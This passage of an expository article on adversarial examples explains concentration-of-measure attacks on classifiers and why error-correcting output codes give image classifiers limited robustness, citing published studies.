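The attack relies on the input's coordinates being independent. After it changes one coordinate, the later coordinates of the original input are still an ordinary sample, so it can leave most of them unchanged. In a Reed–Solomon codeword, however, any k symbols determine all the others. If the attacker changes one of the first k symbols and keeps the rest of those k, the resulting codeword differs from the original in at least n − k + 1 positions. With n = 1,000 and k = 600, that is at least 401 changes, when an attacker might hope to make only about a hundred.

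Etesami and colleagues have a version for sequences in which each part depends on the earlier parts, but it assumes that the later parts are generated after the attacker's change and adapt to it. These adaptations don't count as changes made by the attacker. Someone attacking a finished codeword or photograph would have to make those later changes too.

The attack also needs some ordinary inputs that the classifier gets wrong. On the codeword task, the classifier labels every intact codeword correctly, so the attacker has no errors to steer towards.

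Photographs lie between codewords and inputs whose coordinates are independent. Neighbouring pixels are far from independent, but they do not obey exact rules that a classifier could check. Etesami and colleagues say that their attacks do not rule out robust classifiers for images or speech.

The theory behind these attacks is concentration of measure. In a concentrated space, any set that contains a noticeable share of the inputs, such as a classifier's errors, is close to nearly all inputs. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) estimated from data how concentrated several image collections are, and found strong evidence that concentration is not the main reason classifiers of these images are vulnerable. Image classifiers could therefore, in principle, be much more robust than they are.

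Researchers have since extended the efficient attacks to other distances, but still for idealised data. Etesami and colleagues covered Hamming distances in which changes to some coordinates count more than changes to others, and Gaussian data under the ℓ1 distance, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. For the Gaussian case, they translated each number into a long series of coin tosses, attacked the coin tosses, and translated the result back.

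*New Algorithmic Directions in Optimal Transport and Applications for Product Spaces* (2025) supplied the best possible result for Gaussian data under the ℓ2 distance, which earlier work had left open. In this setting, how far an attacker must move an input does not grow with the number of dimensions. According to the classical theory, if a classifier errs on 1% of inputs, 99% of inputs lie within about 4.7 of an error. This is a small change, since a typical Gaussian input in 10,000 dimensions has length 100. The new algorithm finds such errors in polynomial time, at distances of the same order.

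Garg and colleagues noted in 2019 that the original attack does not cover the ℓ∞ distance, which most image benchmarks use. None of these extensions resolves the ℓ∞ case for photographs. In practice, attackers hardly need such theorems, because gradient-based attacks already work well against most networks.

### Codes in the labels

Since nobody encodes photographs with an error-correcting code, some researchers have applied the code to the classifier's outputs instead. An ordinary network has one output for each class, whereas an output-code network assigns each class a codeword and has one output for each bit of the codeword. It labels an image with the class whose codeword best matches its outputs. The idea dates from the 1990s, when it was meant to correct occasional mistakes by individual outputs.

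*Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Verma and Swami, 2019) proposes these codes as a defence against attacks, with the outputs divided among an ensemble of networks. If an attacker could flip only a few outputs, the code would correct them.

The ten-class code described earlier has 126 bits. Any two codewords differ in 70 of them, so nearest-codeword decoding corrects up to 34 errors. If each output were wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, about 13 would be wrong for a typical image, and the label would almost always be right.

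But an attacker changes the image, and one change can affect all the outputs at once. If a small change makes a cat look like a horse to the network, the 70 outputs that distinguish cats from horses tend to flip together. The code can correct only a limited number of wrong outputs, and it does not guarantee that an attacker with a limited budget for changing pixels will stay within that number.

In a simple case, the code provably makes no difference. Suppose a network first computes a score for each of the ten classes. Each bit of the code divides the classes into two groups of five, and the corresponding output is the total score of one group minus the total score of the other. To measure how well the outputs match the codeword of class c, the decoder adds the outputs where the codeword has a 1 and subtracts those where it has a 0. The result is

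140 × (score of c) − 14 × (sum of all ten scores).

The second term is the same for every class, so the best match is always the class with the highest score. An ordinary network with the same ten scores would give the same answer. Any change to the image that fools the ordinary network therefore also fools the coded one, even though the 126-bit code has a large minimum distance.

Real output-code networks are more complicated, and their designers try to make the outputs fail separately. *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) trains the binary classifiers to differ from one another. It reports accuracies on attacked images up to 14.8 percentage points higher than those of Verma and Swami's method on MNIST and up to 17.4 points higher on CIFAR-10. Combining the method with adversarial training improved accuracy by about 18 points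 over adversarial training alone. These results come from well-known attacks, which may not exploit weaknesses specific to this defence.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented all 13 published defences they examined, including Verma and Swami's. The designers of many of these defences had already tested them with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have worked against all 13. *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes* (2020) also questioned defences that use such codes. New versions of these defences continue to appear, such as *Contrastive ECOC* (2025).

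An output code could limit the attacker if each output depended on a different part of the image. Suppose an image consisted of 126 separate patches and each output depended on a different one. An attacker who could alter 34 pixels would reach at most 34 patches and flip at most 34 outputs, which the code could correct. But every patch would have to contain enough information to place the object in the right group of five classes, and a patch of blue sky is little help in telling a bird from an aeroplane. Even then, the code would help only against attackers who must leave most of the image unchanged. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can alter all 126 patches at once.
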